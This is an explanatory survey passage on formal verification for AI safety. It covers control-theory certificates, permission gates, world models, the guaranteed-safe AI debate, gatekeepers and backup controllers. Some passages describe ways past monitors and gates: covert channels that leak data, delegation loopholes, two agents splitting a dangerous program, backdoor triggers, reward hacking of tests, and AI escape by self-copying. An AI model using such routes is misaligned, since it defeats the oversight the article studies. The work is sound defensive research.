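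Verification can also be easier when the allowed inputs have a simple structure. Suppose a model behaved exactly like a machine with 100 internal states, and a second machine with 5 states tracked whether the text so far was an allowed input. Together they would have 500 states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a program could check all 25 million combinations of state and next token, and the result would cover allowed prompts of every length.

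Agarwal and colleagues work towards this by approximating a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine of roughly this kind. But their procedure fills a table by running the model on every pair of short token sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries if each sequence is at most one token long, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ if each is at most two. Building the automaton therefore brings back the problem of enumeration unless the vocabulary is small.

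Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, limit the outputs instead. They start from one prompt and follow only the likeliest next tokens, for example the top three or enough to reach 90 per cent probability. Following the top three for ten steps produces at most 59,049 texts, and a program can calculate exactly how likely these are to have some measurable feature, such as similarity to a copyrighted passage. However, if each step covers 90 per cent of the probability, ten steps cover only about 35 per cent. The method leaves out the unlikely texts, so it can miss the rare failures that a safety proof most needs to exclude.

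Reading an agent's weights doesn't always make its safety tractable to verify. For agents with limited memory, Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding safety is PSPACE-complete even when the verifier has the agent's full description. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including all of NP. The problem is this hard because an agent can use its context as a general computer's memory, so predicting what it does may require running the whole calculation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly proves that no universal procedure for certifying highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and tractable.

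A designer doesn't need a universal verification procedure and can instead choose a restricted system that isn't hard to verify. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that the worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. It is unknown whether ordinary training already leads to models that are easier to verify. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves that one extra attention head can create exponentially many models that imitate the intended one except on special trigger inputs, but it leaves open whether training's biases rule most of them out.

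### A condition on one step

Control engineers also use barrier certificates to prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state. Like the Lyapunov condition, these require checking only a single step of the system's behavior. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes them as functions that separate the starting states from the unsafe ones, and that can be used to prove by induction that no trajectory crosses between them.

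An assistant can have a barrier of this kind if a program outside the model, called a gate, adds up the day's payments and refuses any that would take the total above $500. The total starts at zero, and no permitted step takes it past the limit, so it never exceeds $500, however long the assistant works and whatever the language model proposes.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce without blocking anything legitimate. Every violation must occur at a definite step, and the gate must be able to recognise it in time to block it. Spending caps qualify, and so does a rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access. "Never email personal data to an unapproved address" qualifies only if the gate can reliably identify personal data, and in practice a fallible classifier has to make that judgment.

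The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't qualify, because there is no definite step at which the assistant has broken it. The confirmation might still come. The gate can't take back a payment that has already been made, and refusing the payment in advance would also stop assistants that were going to confirm.

Stability is an "eventually" property because the system has to settle at the target. Engineers can prove it because they know what the controller does in each state and have a quantity that falls at every step. A gate that only refuses actions can't make a language model finish its work. Proving that the model will finish would require a quantity that falls at every step of a task such as planning a holiday. The number of unfinished items on a list might work, but only if there is an exact test for when an item is finished. Otherwise the model could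 tick off items it has done badly.

### Permissions against hard cases

An invariant is a condition that every step preserves. For an assistant, a natural candidate is that it never acts outside its granted permissions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists related conditions that a program can check, such as staying within budget, avoiding forbidden tools and keeping a complete log. Permissions are exact and apply to single actions, but in several cases they are hard to apply.

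Suppose an assistant may read confidential files and may also email people outside the company. Each action is permitted, but together they can leak a secret. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) handles this by labeling whatever the assistant reads from a confidential file and treating a later message to an outsider as a disclosure. The invariant still holds because the gate now keeps these labels from one action to the next. But the paper doesn't claim to track undeclared channels. For example, an assistant that had read a salary of $73,000 could signal the figure by proposing a meeting at 7:30.

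Delegation creates another loophole, because an assistant could ask an agent with wider permissions to act for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) closes it by allowing only actions that every agent in the chain has permission to take. Suppose the assistant may read email and make payments, and a booking agent may make payments and reserve rooms. When the booking agent works for the assistant, it can make payments but not reserve rooms. It is possible to prove that a system follows this rule, but the rule blocks the reservation the assistant requested unless the user also gives the assistant permission to reserve rooms.

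Cooperation between agents is harder to handle. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. In Franco and Gershenson's version, two agents split a dangerous program into halves, neither of which counts as dangerous. One agent runs the first half and sends the result to the other, which runs the second. Gates that each monitor one agent let both requests through, even if they can identify the dangerous program perfectly. A single monitor covering both agents would see both halves, but the agents may belong to different organisations.

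Refusing an action can also be unsafe, as when a car in the fast lane does nothing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that a guardrail should steer an agent back to safety instead of merely stopping it. Their learned guardrails did so in experiments on simulated driving and online commerce, but the experiments don't prove that they always will. A permission system therefore needs a safe fallback in every state it allows.

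Finally, harmful advice breaks no permission at all. An assistant that may talk to its user may say "take two tablets".

### A bound for any controller

Permissions treat an action as either safe or forbidden, but many useful actions carry a small risk. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) come closer to what control engineers do. They reduce the assistant's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write to files and whether it is in a protected directory. They use logs of past actions to estimate how each type of action changes these facts, and they allow for error in the estimates. They then work backwards from the end of the task, assuming that the controller always picks the most dangerous action the gate permits.

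The result is an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm during the task, and it holds for every controller behind the gate. Tests of one gate with seven controllers, six of them built on language models with public weights, recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs.

Unlike the guarantee from a Lyapunov proof, this limit can grow with the length of the task. If the gate permits an action with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, a controller that takes it 50 times has a 4.9 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The calculation also assumes that stopping is always safe and that the chosen facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. If the rest of the history can shift the probabilities slightly, Baheri and Wei add a correction that grows with the number of steps. For a shift of 0.01 by their measure, the correction can reach 25 percentage points over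 50 steps.

A gate that permits only stopping gets a perfect score, which Baheri and Wei call "safe and useless". Their program therefore starts with a permissive gate and removes actions one at a time, prioritizing those that are least necessary for the task and whose removal most reduces risk.

### Whether the provable properties matter

Sceptics doubt that proofs of this sort address what people fear from AI. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library argues that a model has far too many weights to reason about, and that safety researchers would do better to work directly on what could go wrong. The proofs about language models so far give the sceptics some support, because they concern tasks such as choosing a closing quotation mark, which are not what people worry about.

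The usual reply is that a narrow guarantee can still prevent a large loss. A daily cap on total payments doesn't prevent bad advice, but it limits how much a confused or hijacked assistant can spend. This depends on how the cap is worded. The level 3 rule in the table caps only the payments to each recipient, so the assistant could still send $50,000 a day to each of a hundred recipients.

The reply gives less support to the claim that developers should train general models for proof. Spending caps and permission rules hold for any model behind the gate, which Baheri and Wei count as an advantage because developers replace models every few months. But this also means that the proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Training for proof would matter most for properties that a gate can't enforce, such as giving sound advice or finishing a task properly, but nobody can yet state these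 properties exactly.

The value of a narrow proof depends on what it leaves out. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* criticises a proposal to require proof that whatever a DNA synthesiser makes is safe for humans, which would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a fixed list of sequences, the proof only has to show that the machine compares each order with the list correctly and refuses every match. That would stop someone from ordering a listed virus, but not a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list.

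## Proofs that hold only relative to a model of the world

Checking DNA orders against a fixed list doesn't require a description of the human body, but claims about outcomes usually require a model of the surroundings, which is the last item in the argument's third premise. Control engineers have good models, but even theirs contain errors.

### Errors in the equations of motion

The 2 in the system x(next) = 2x + u comes from measurement. If the real system multiplies the deviation by a different number a, the controller u = −1.5x turns x into (a − 1.5)x. The deviation still shrinks if a lies between 0.5 and 2.5. If a is 2.6, the deviation grows by a tenth at every step, even though the proof for a = 2 is correct.

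An engineer who knows only that a lies between 1.8 and 2.2 can prove stability for the whole range, because each step then shrinks the deviation to at most 0.7 of its previous size. Errors that don't shrink near the target weaken the guarantee more. Suppose gusts add up to 0.1 in either direction at every step. The same controller brings the state to within about 0.2 of the target, but there a gust can cancel the progress of each step, so nobody can prove that the state gets any closer. If u can't exceed 1 in size, the gusts also shrink the region of attraction from everything within 1 of the target to everything within 0.9. With that limit on u, this controller has no guarantee once gusts can exceed a third, because a run of bad gusts can carry the state from the target itself to a point from which the controller can't bring it back.

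Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, define the region of attraction more strictly, as the states from which the system reaches a target (a point or a larger set) under every sequence of disturbances from a known bounded set. Under this definition, the Lyapunov function must decrease for every combination of state and disturbance. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), this makes both training and verification "significantly more demanding".

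The second pendulum experiment by Junnarkar and colleagues suggests that allowing for an imprecise motor makes the certified area smaller and verification slower. The motor's push could differ from the command by up to 25 per cent, and by a different amount at each step. In the first experiment, the only disturbance was a small outside push. The certified area for the initial controller and certificate was 6.0 in the second experiment, compared with 8.2 in the first, and verification took 21 minutes instead of 9. After joint training, the area was 8.1 compared with 12.5, and the whole job took 115 minutes instead of 32. The experiments proved different properties, so the comparison is only rough.

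Sometimes engineers have no equations for the system they want to control. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) first fits a model to recorded data, then trains and verifies a controller and a Lyapunov function on that model. It also describes earlier work that bounds the fitted model's error using a limit on how fast the functions involved can change. For example, suppose a fitted model is exactly right at measured states 0.01 apart, and its error changes by at most 4 times the distance moved. No state between them is more than 0.005 from a measurement, so the error never exceeds 0.02, and the engineer can treat it as a small disturbance.

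However, the measurements can't establish the 4, because the real system might change abruptly between two of them. Covering the range from −1 to 1 at this spacing also takes 201 measurements in one dimension and about 66 trillion in six.

### Six levels of world model

A system that advises patients or trades shares has no equations of motion. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible substitutes by how much safety each would provide if it worked, as they do with specifications. The table's examples are for a system that runs an electricity grid.

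| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past records of the grid |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the grid's next state |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made | An AI system that proposes and weighs many explanations of power cuts |
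| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations and failure rates that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A model of a power line derived from electromagnetism, with proved limits on its error |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The software never issues two contradictory commands at once |

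Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-made models, such as those used for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems high for the pendulum equations in the control papers, since nobody has proved that they cover all the bending and friction possible in a real pendulum. The drone benchmark in the verification contest, which replaces the equations of flight with a trained network, is at level 1.

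Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-made models of people, economies and ecosystems may not be accurate enough. Language models could write such models as readable programs for experts to audit, but the programs might predict badly. Models learned from data tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. In theory, keeping every explanation that fits the data and weighting each by its probability would fix this, but the exact calculation is usually intractable.

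The surroundings can also change in response to the system, whereas a pendulum's dynamics stay the same however it is controlled. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

### Models that allow more than the world does

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself amount to a general AI system. They suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check them all.

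A model of this kind is a sound over-approximation if it allows everything that can happen in the world, and possibly more. Anything the verifier proves about everything the model allows is then also true of the world. The range from 1.8 to 2.2 for *a* works this way. Li and colleagues also over-approximate when they draw boxes around all the states a system could reach in one step, but their boxes allow for imprecise arithmetic, not for uncertainty about the physics.

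The verifier can prove less when the model assumes less. Suppose a self-driving car must never be moving when it touches a pedestrian, and the model says only that pedestrians move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. The car must be able to stop before anyone ahead can reach its path. If it can slow by 5 metres per second every second, and we ignore its reaction time, it may drive at 36 kilometres per hour when the nearest pedestrian is 6 metres to the side, but only 6 kilometres per hour when someone is 1 metre away, as on most pavements. The guarantee holds even for drunk, distracted and suicidal pedestrians, but it limits the car to about walking pace on a busy street. It fails for cyclists, who can move faster than the model allows.

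Limiting what people might do with information is much harder. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author's defence of the 2024 paper, proposes accepting an answer from an untrusted AI system only with a proof that it is the unique correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. A reader of the post suggests modelling people as impossible to manipulate with fewer than some number N of bits. Twenty such answers could in principle select one of about a million messages, and nobody knows a safe value for N. The scheme also suits few requests, because many, such as where to go on holiday, have no unique correct answer.

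### A small chance of error at every step

Even a generous model may sometimes be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proved relative to it will hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum takes 100 steps a second, so 1,000 steps last ten seconds.

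This figure is a lower limit. Many errors in a model do no harm, so the real chance of success may be much higher, but the proof doesn't justify a higher number. The formula also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. If 0.001 is only the average rate, the guaranteed chance of success after 1,000 steps could be anywhere from zero, if a different thousandth of all runs goes wrong at each step, to 99.9 per cent, if the same thousandth goes wrong every time.

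Over-approximation lowers ε. Suppose the gusts in the example exceed 0.1 at one step in 1,000, and 0.2 at one step in 100,000. A proof that allows for gusts up to 0.1 shows that the system gets to within 0.2 of the target from any starting state within 0.9 of it, but the proof's assumption about gusts has only a 37 per cent chance of holding for 1,000 steps. Allowing for gusts up to 0.2 raises that chance to 99 per cent, but the proof then covers only starting states within 0.8 of the target and shows only that the system gets to within 0.4.

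A verifier cannot determine how often gusts exceed 0.2, so someone has to measure it. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, an engineer needs about 300,000 independent measurements, none above 0.2, taken in the conditions in which the system will run. The final figure therefore still depends on the kind of testing the proof was supposed to improve on.

### Dickson's objections

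Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs about AI systems will at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be true without predicting the temperature. This is a good answer where someone can establish such a bound, as engineers can for motors and power lines and control researchers routinely do.

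Dickson also objects that a proof would need detailed and complete data about the world's starting state. Ammann answers that only a model that predicts a single exact future needs such data. Control proofs support Ammann's answer because they cover a region of starting states, so an engineer only has to know that the system starts somewhere inside it.

The answer is weaker for biology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. A model could allow for every kind of cell consistent with present knowledge, but many useful drugs would be toxic to some of those cells, so the verifier would have to reject them.

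Dickson's best example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had proved nothing about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail. Ammann concedes that the formally verified systems people now rely on are simpler than the ones guaranteed-safe AI is meant for, and that they took a great deal of labour. But he replies that AI will soon help people write much better models, and that verified software would be valuable even if proofs never extended to physical systems.

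AI systems have become far better at proving theorems since Ammann wrote this, but a proof about a Mars landing, unlike a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, needs data about Mars. An AI system can quickly write down a model of the Martian atmosphere, but somebody still has to compare it with the real atmosphere. Dickson's point about the lander therefore still describes practice accurately, but it doesn't show that a proof about a landing is impossible. The proofs about the certified drones are a small version of such a proof, and they hold relative to equations of flight that leave out the wind.

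Another objection is that it is hard to tell whether a given machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system. These would help against a swapped program or a forged certificate, but they wouldn't reveal omissions in the proof's description of the hardware.

### Moving the problem into the model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that proving a system safe relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem. Hatfield-Dodds says "you've just moved it around a bit", because you now have to show that the model matches the world, and would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why.

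Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They write that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to the talk in a comment below Ammann's post. He points out that every branch of engineering already simplifies the world until people can solve its problems, and that chip designers follow rules that give strong guarantees about how their chips behave.

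Writing the assumptions down helps, because an outsider can then challenge the claim that nobody on a pavement moves faster than 3 metres per second. But the reply shows only that other methods have the same difficulty, and its severity varies. A daily spending cap depends on little more than every payment going through the gate, while a proof that an assistant's advice harms nobody depends on a model of the people who read the advice.

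Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow. The controller u = −1.5x reliably reaches its target for any a between 0.5 and 2.5, because it corrects its course at every step, so we can infer very little about a from its success. A capable AI system could likewise succeed by noticing mistakes and adjusting. Even if it had an accurate model, people might not be able to read it.

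The argument about DNA synthesisers is a good test of these replies. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson both doubt that anyone could model what an arbitrary sequence does to a human body. Ammann suggests asking only whether any protein of a virus could help it through the membrane of a human cell, which requires a model of just a tiny patch of membrane. A virus that can't enter cells can't infect anyone. But this check would reject some helpful gene therapies, and it would miss a sequence that codes for a toxin, which can do harm without a virus entering any cell. Ammann also admits that the wider scheme the check belongs to is beyond present abilities.

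Omohundro proposes something simpler, a machine that makes only the sequences that a biosafety board has approved. This avoids the weakness of a list of forbidden sequences, because a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought of is not on the approved list either. The proof needs no biology because the board now makes the biological judgments, as Hatfield-Dodds would predict. But the board has to judge only sequences that somebody wants to make, and it can refuse when in doubt.

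### Monitors and short horizons

Engineers can watch for signs that a model is wrong. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. Representing it as three imaginary springs worked well enough, though no limit on the error was proved. A run-time monitor could compare the ball's real path with the predicted one and switch to a more cautious controller when they differ.

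In the example with limited action, a monitor can calculate the size of each gust from the last two states and the action between them. Suppose the proof allows for gusts up to 0.1, and a gust of 0.4 arrives. If the state was at 0.3, it moves to 0.55 and the controller can still recover. If it was at 0.85, it moves to 1.1, and even full effort can't bring it back. The monitor detects the error equally quickly in both cases, but detection protects the system only if there is still time to respond. The proof therefore has to keep the system away from states where one bad step would make recovery impossible.

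In a comment below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. But the remark is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests that no further checking is needed.

Dickson expects any guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful if the system must obtain a new one before each period ends, and otherwise switches to a safe mode. Starting each period from a new observation stops prediction errors from building up, but it doesn't make each step less likely to go wrong. With ε = 0.001, a ten-step guarantee holds with a probability of 99 per cent, and the probability that a hundred in a row all hold is again 37 per cent. Shorter periods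 raise the overall probability only if something between them, such as a monitor, catches errors before they do harm.

### Where the defenders draw the line

Hatfield-Dodds thinks it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound over-approximations that are loose enough to be true and still tight enough to prove something useful. This is plainly too pessimistic about motors, since Junnarkar and colleagues built such an over-approximation for one, but the approach's defenders largely share that pessimism about people. Ammann considers the approach best suited to areas with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out. Ammann also doesn't think it promising for chatbots.

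Individual behaviour averages out only when people act more or less independently. If each of a million households independently has a 1 per cent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, the number that do will almost always be within 500 of 10,000. At half-time in a big football match, many people boil kettles at once and the estimate fails. Traders in a market watch one another all day, so a model that averages over them is least reliable in a panic, when a proof would matter most.

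Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood areas when they argue that the approach is feasible, and to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is needed. Omohundro's main reply to the talk is an argument that it is needed. Omohundro says that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness. If this is right, it is a reason to want a proof about a general assistant, but it doesn't provide the model of users that the proof would need. On the defenders' own account, then, the third premise fails for a chatbot, at least for claims about what happens to its users.

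### What training for proof leaves unchanged

Designing a network to be easier to verify does not make the model of the world more accurate. Neither certified training nor a better architecture shows whether a is 2 or 2.6.

Training can make a controller tolerate a larger error, but someone must first state how large that error can be. The controller u = −2x works for any a between 1 and 3, so it still works at a = 2.6, where u = −1.5x fails. Junnarkar and colleagues' joint training likewise enlarged the area they could certify with an unreliable motor, but they chose the 25 per cent limit themselves. If a worn motor loses 40 per cent of its strength, the proof no longer applies, however the controller was trained.

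When the model is learned, training for proof can make the problem worse, as it can with a learned specification. Training rewards a larger certified region, and that region can grow most easily where the system looks easier to control in the learned model than it is in reality.

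## Guaranteed-safe AI: which part of the system is built for proof

A guaranteed-safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has a quantitative safety guarantee that a verifier derives from a safety specification and a world model. The definition does not restrict how developers build the AI itself. If the verifier can establish that each output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network that produced the output. A developer could therefore build a guaranteed-safe system around an ordinary language model without training any component to make proofs easier.

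This is easy to miss because the same paper calls it "crucial" to use formal methods in designing AI components, including in training neural networks. The two positions are compatible because a proof can be about different parts of a system. In the example x(next) = 2x + u, an engineer who wants to control the state x has at least five choices.

| Part built for proof | What the engineer establishes | What the network has to do |
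|---|---|---|
| The network | Its output lies between −3x and −x at every state | Meet this condition everywhere |
| Each output | The action proposed now moves the state closer to zero | Propose such actions most of the time |
| Code that replaces the network | The formula u = −1.5x halves the state | Suggest the formula, after which nobody runs the network |
| A backup controller | After the proposed action, the backup can still bring the state to zero | Nothing |
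| A learned world model | The multiplier lies between 1.8 and 2.2 | Depends on the controller the engineer then proves |

### Certificates for a neural controller

The neural-control idea of shaping the network itself also appears in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and proposes neural certificates instead. Lyapunov functions are the standard example. AI finds the certificate, which is the hard part, and a small trusted program checks it. When a certificate fails, AI agents could use the counterexamples in the next search.

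Ammann describes training the certificate but not reshaping the controller to suit it. That is closer to auditing, and it can fail where joint training would succeed. If a controller applies u = −0.9x and the state grows by a tenth at every step, there is no certificate to find. Joint training could succeed by changing the −0.9 to −1.5. When the controller is already good, joint training adds less. In Junnarkar and colleagues' first pendulum experiment, training the certificate alone gave more than half the improvement of joint training.

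ARIA also funds work on certificates for systems that behave randomly. Its *Funded projects* lists an active University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates, which use a quantity that falls on average but may rise at some steps. Suppose that at each step a controller halves the state x with probability 0.9, and a fault doubles it with probability 0.1. The average value of x² after one step is 0.9 × 0.25x² + 0.1 × 4x², or 0.625x². This average decrease is enough to prove that x approaches zero with probability 1, even though x² quadruples whenever the fault occurs.

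### A gatekeeper for plans and code

Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice of the programme's first funding call, describes ARIA's goal of combining scientific world models and mathematical proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. The agents' outputs would reach the world only after a verifier had approved them.

Suppose an AI system plans the next hour's electricity for a town that needs between 80 and 100 megawatts. A local power station supplies part of this, and the rest comes over a line that can carry up to 60 megawatts. If the station is set to produce 45 megawatts, the line will carry between 35 and 55, so the gatekeeper accepts the plan. If the station is set to produce 30, the line might have to carry 70, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan, even if it is cheaper and demand will probably stay low.

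Neither check involves the network that produced the plan, which makes the proof much easier. The gatekeeper needs a proof about only one plan, while a proof about the planner would have to cover every forecast it might receive. Similarly, in the control example, a gatekeeper at x = 0.6 only has to check that u lies between −1.8 and −0.6. The network's graph may go outside the lines −3x and −x at other values of x, which does no harm unless the system reaches them.

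As with proofs in Lean, an untrusted AI system can write the proof as well as the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the program that checks the proof can be a few hundred lines long. The output can also be software. In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C to Rust and has to show that both versions do the same thing, but nobody has to prove anything about the model itself.

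This matters most if the AI system might be hostile. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as high-security containment for systems that people may no longer be able to deal with safely, for example because they could exploit human psychology or copy themselves to other computers. A valid proof about a plan holds even if the AI has bad intentions, but the specification must then rule out every harm the plan could conceal.

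A gatekeeper can only reject bad outputs. If the AI system keeps proposing plans it can't justify, none of them will be carried out. Training for proof can therefore still be useful here, but its purpose is to make the system better at producing outputs with proofs.

### Models that prove each answer

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model this way in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Their test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both.

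The greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. Along with this answer, the model has to supply two integers by which to multiply 30 and 42 so that the results add up to 6. For example, 3 and −2 work, since 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no pair of integers would have worked, because adding a multiple of 30 to a multiple of 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

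Soundness is a property of the verifier and holds in the worst case. Whatever the input and whichever model produced the answer, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a small number fixed in advance. For common divisors, s is zero. The model's success rate is guaranteed only on average. On inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β, so its answers are right with probability at least β − s. A user can't tell from this average whether the model will prove its answer to a particular question.

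Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million weights, on numbers up to 10,000. A model with ordinary training was right 99.8 per cent of the time but gave no proofs. A model trained to imitate accepted proofs was right 98.8 per cent of the time and proved 60.3 per cent of its answers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model learned only from its own attempts that the verifier accepted. This raised the proved share to 78.3 per cent but took millions of training steps. The best method added intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples. After 100,000 training steps, that model was right 98.6 per cent of the time and proved 96.0 per cent of its answers.

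Proof therefore reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The verifier rejected 4 per cent of the best model's answers, and about two thirds of these were right, but a user without another way to check can't tell which. For arithmetic, the user can ask again, but a drone needs a new action many times a second, so it can't wait for a proof that may never come. A certified controller avoids this problem because its proof is finished before takeoff and covers every state in a region.

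Language model developers now widely use a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues regard as an implementation of their own method. The reward is only as reliable as the check behind it. If the check is a set of tests, a program can pass by handling only the tested cases. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, recommends rewarding code that carries a checked proof. This reward would be much harder to game, because the proof must cover all cases. ARIA plans to release its tools openly so that AI companies can train on them.

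The method still needs an exact definition of a right answer. Amit and colleagues wrote their verifier by hand, and each new task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model. In theory, such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE if the verifier can exchange several rounds of messages with the model, though the model may need enormous computing power to produce them. But whether medical advice is good is not such a problem until somebody defines good advice exactly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores verifiers that are themselves learned. These could cover more tasks, but a model might learn during training to exploit their mistakes.

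That paper also mentions certificates that prove a given output really came from a given model. They would expose a company that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but they don't show that the answer is right.

### Code in place of the network

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest replacing neural networks, or important parts of them, with ordinary software that engineers can verify. They credit the idea to Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. AI could write the software directly, or tools could examine a trained network and turn what it has learned into code. For the second approach, they cite work by Michaud and colleagues.

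Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, can start without a network. Suppose an engineer wants a controller of the form u = −kx for a system whose multiplier lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The state shrinks at every step if the multiplier minus k always lies between −1 and 1, which holds when k is between 1.2 and 2.8. A solver can return any value in this range, such as 2, and the resulting program is correct by construction. But the engineer had to choose the form u = −kx, and for most tasks that people give to neural networks, nobody knows a suitable form.

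Distillation uses a trained network to find a simple formula that can be proved to work. Suppose reinforcement learning has produced a network whose output is close to −1.5x but varies slightly from it. An engineer who notices the pattern can write u = −1.5x, prove that it works, and discard the network. The formula doesn't have to match the network exactly, because only the formula will run. A difference can make the system perform worse but can't invalidate the proof. With the sparse autoencoders that Ladner and Althoff retrained, the language model keeps running, so every difference between it and its stand-in weakens the conclusion.

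The conversions of language models into code described earlier are modest. Somani replaced only two attention heads, and other converted programs can still contain errors. Verification would expose such an error if someone had written an exact specification, but it wouldn't repair the program.

There may also be no short program that does what the network does. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. A network that plays well may rely on thousands of small evaluations of positions, and code that reproduced them all might be as hard to understand as the network. Distilling a network into code is more promising for parts that carry out a definite procedure, such as sorting a list, than for parts that depend on many weak clues.

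### A backup that can recover the system

An engineer can also prove something about the network's backup instead of the network itself. In her reply to critics of the approach, Ammann describes a "black-box simplex" design, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system and a simpler baseline controller is ready to take over. The advanced controller doesn't have to be provably safe at every future step, as long as it keeps the system in a state from which the baseline controller can recover it.

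In the example where u must lie between −1 and 1, the backup applies u = −1.5x, cut to these limits, and can recover from any state strictly between −1 and 1. Suppose the state is 0.4 and the network proposes u = 0.1, which would move it to 0.9. That is further from the target, but the backup could still recover, so a monitor allows the action. If the network proposes u = 0.3, the next state would be 1.1, from which the backup could not recover. The monitor rejects the proposal and the backup acts instead, moving the state to 0.2. Gusts of up to 0.1 shrink the recoverable region to states less than 0.9 from the target, so the monitor must then reject any action that would, without a gust, put the state 0.8 or more from the target.

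The monitor doesn't need access to the network's weights, and it predicts only a short way ahead. One step is enough here because the monitor receives each action before it takes effect. Ammann's version predicts at least two steps, so that the baseline controller can take over on the next step if the step after that would be dangerous.

The proof shows that the state stays recoverable, which is less than a Lyapunov function shows. The network could still hold the state at 0.9 forever by applying u = −0.9 and never reach the target. To guarantee that the system reaches it, the engineer could permanently hand control to the backup after a fixed number of steps.

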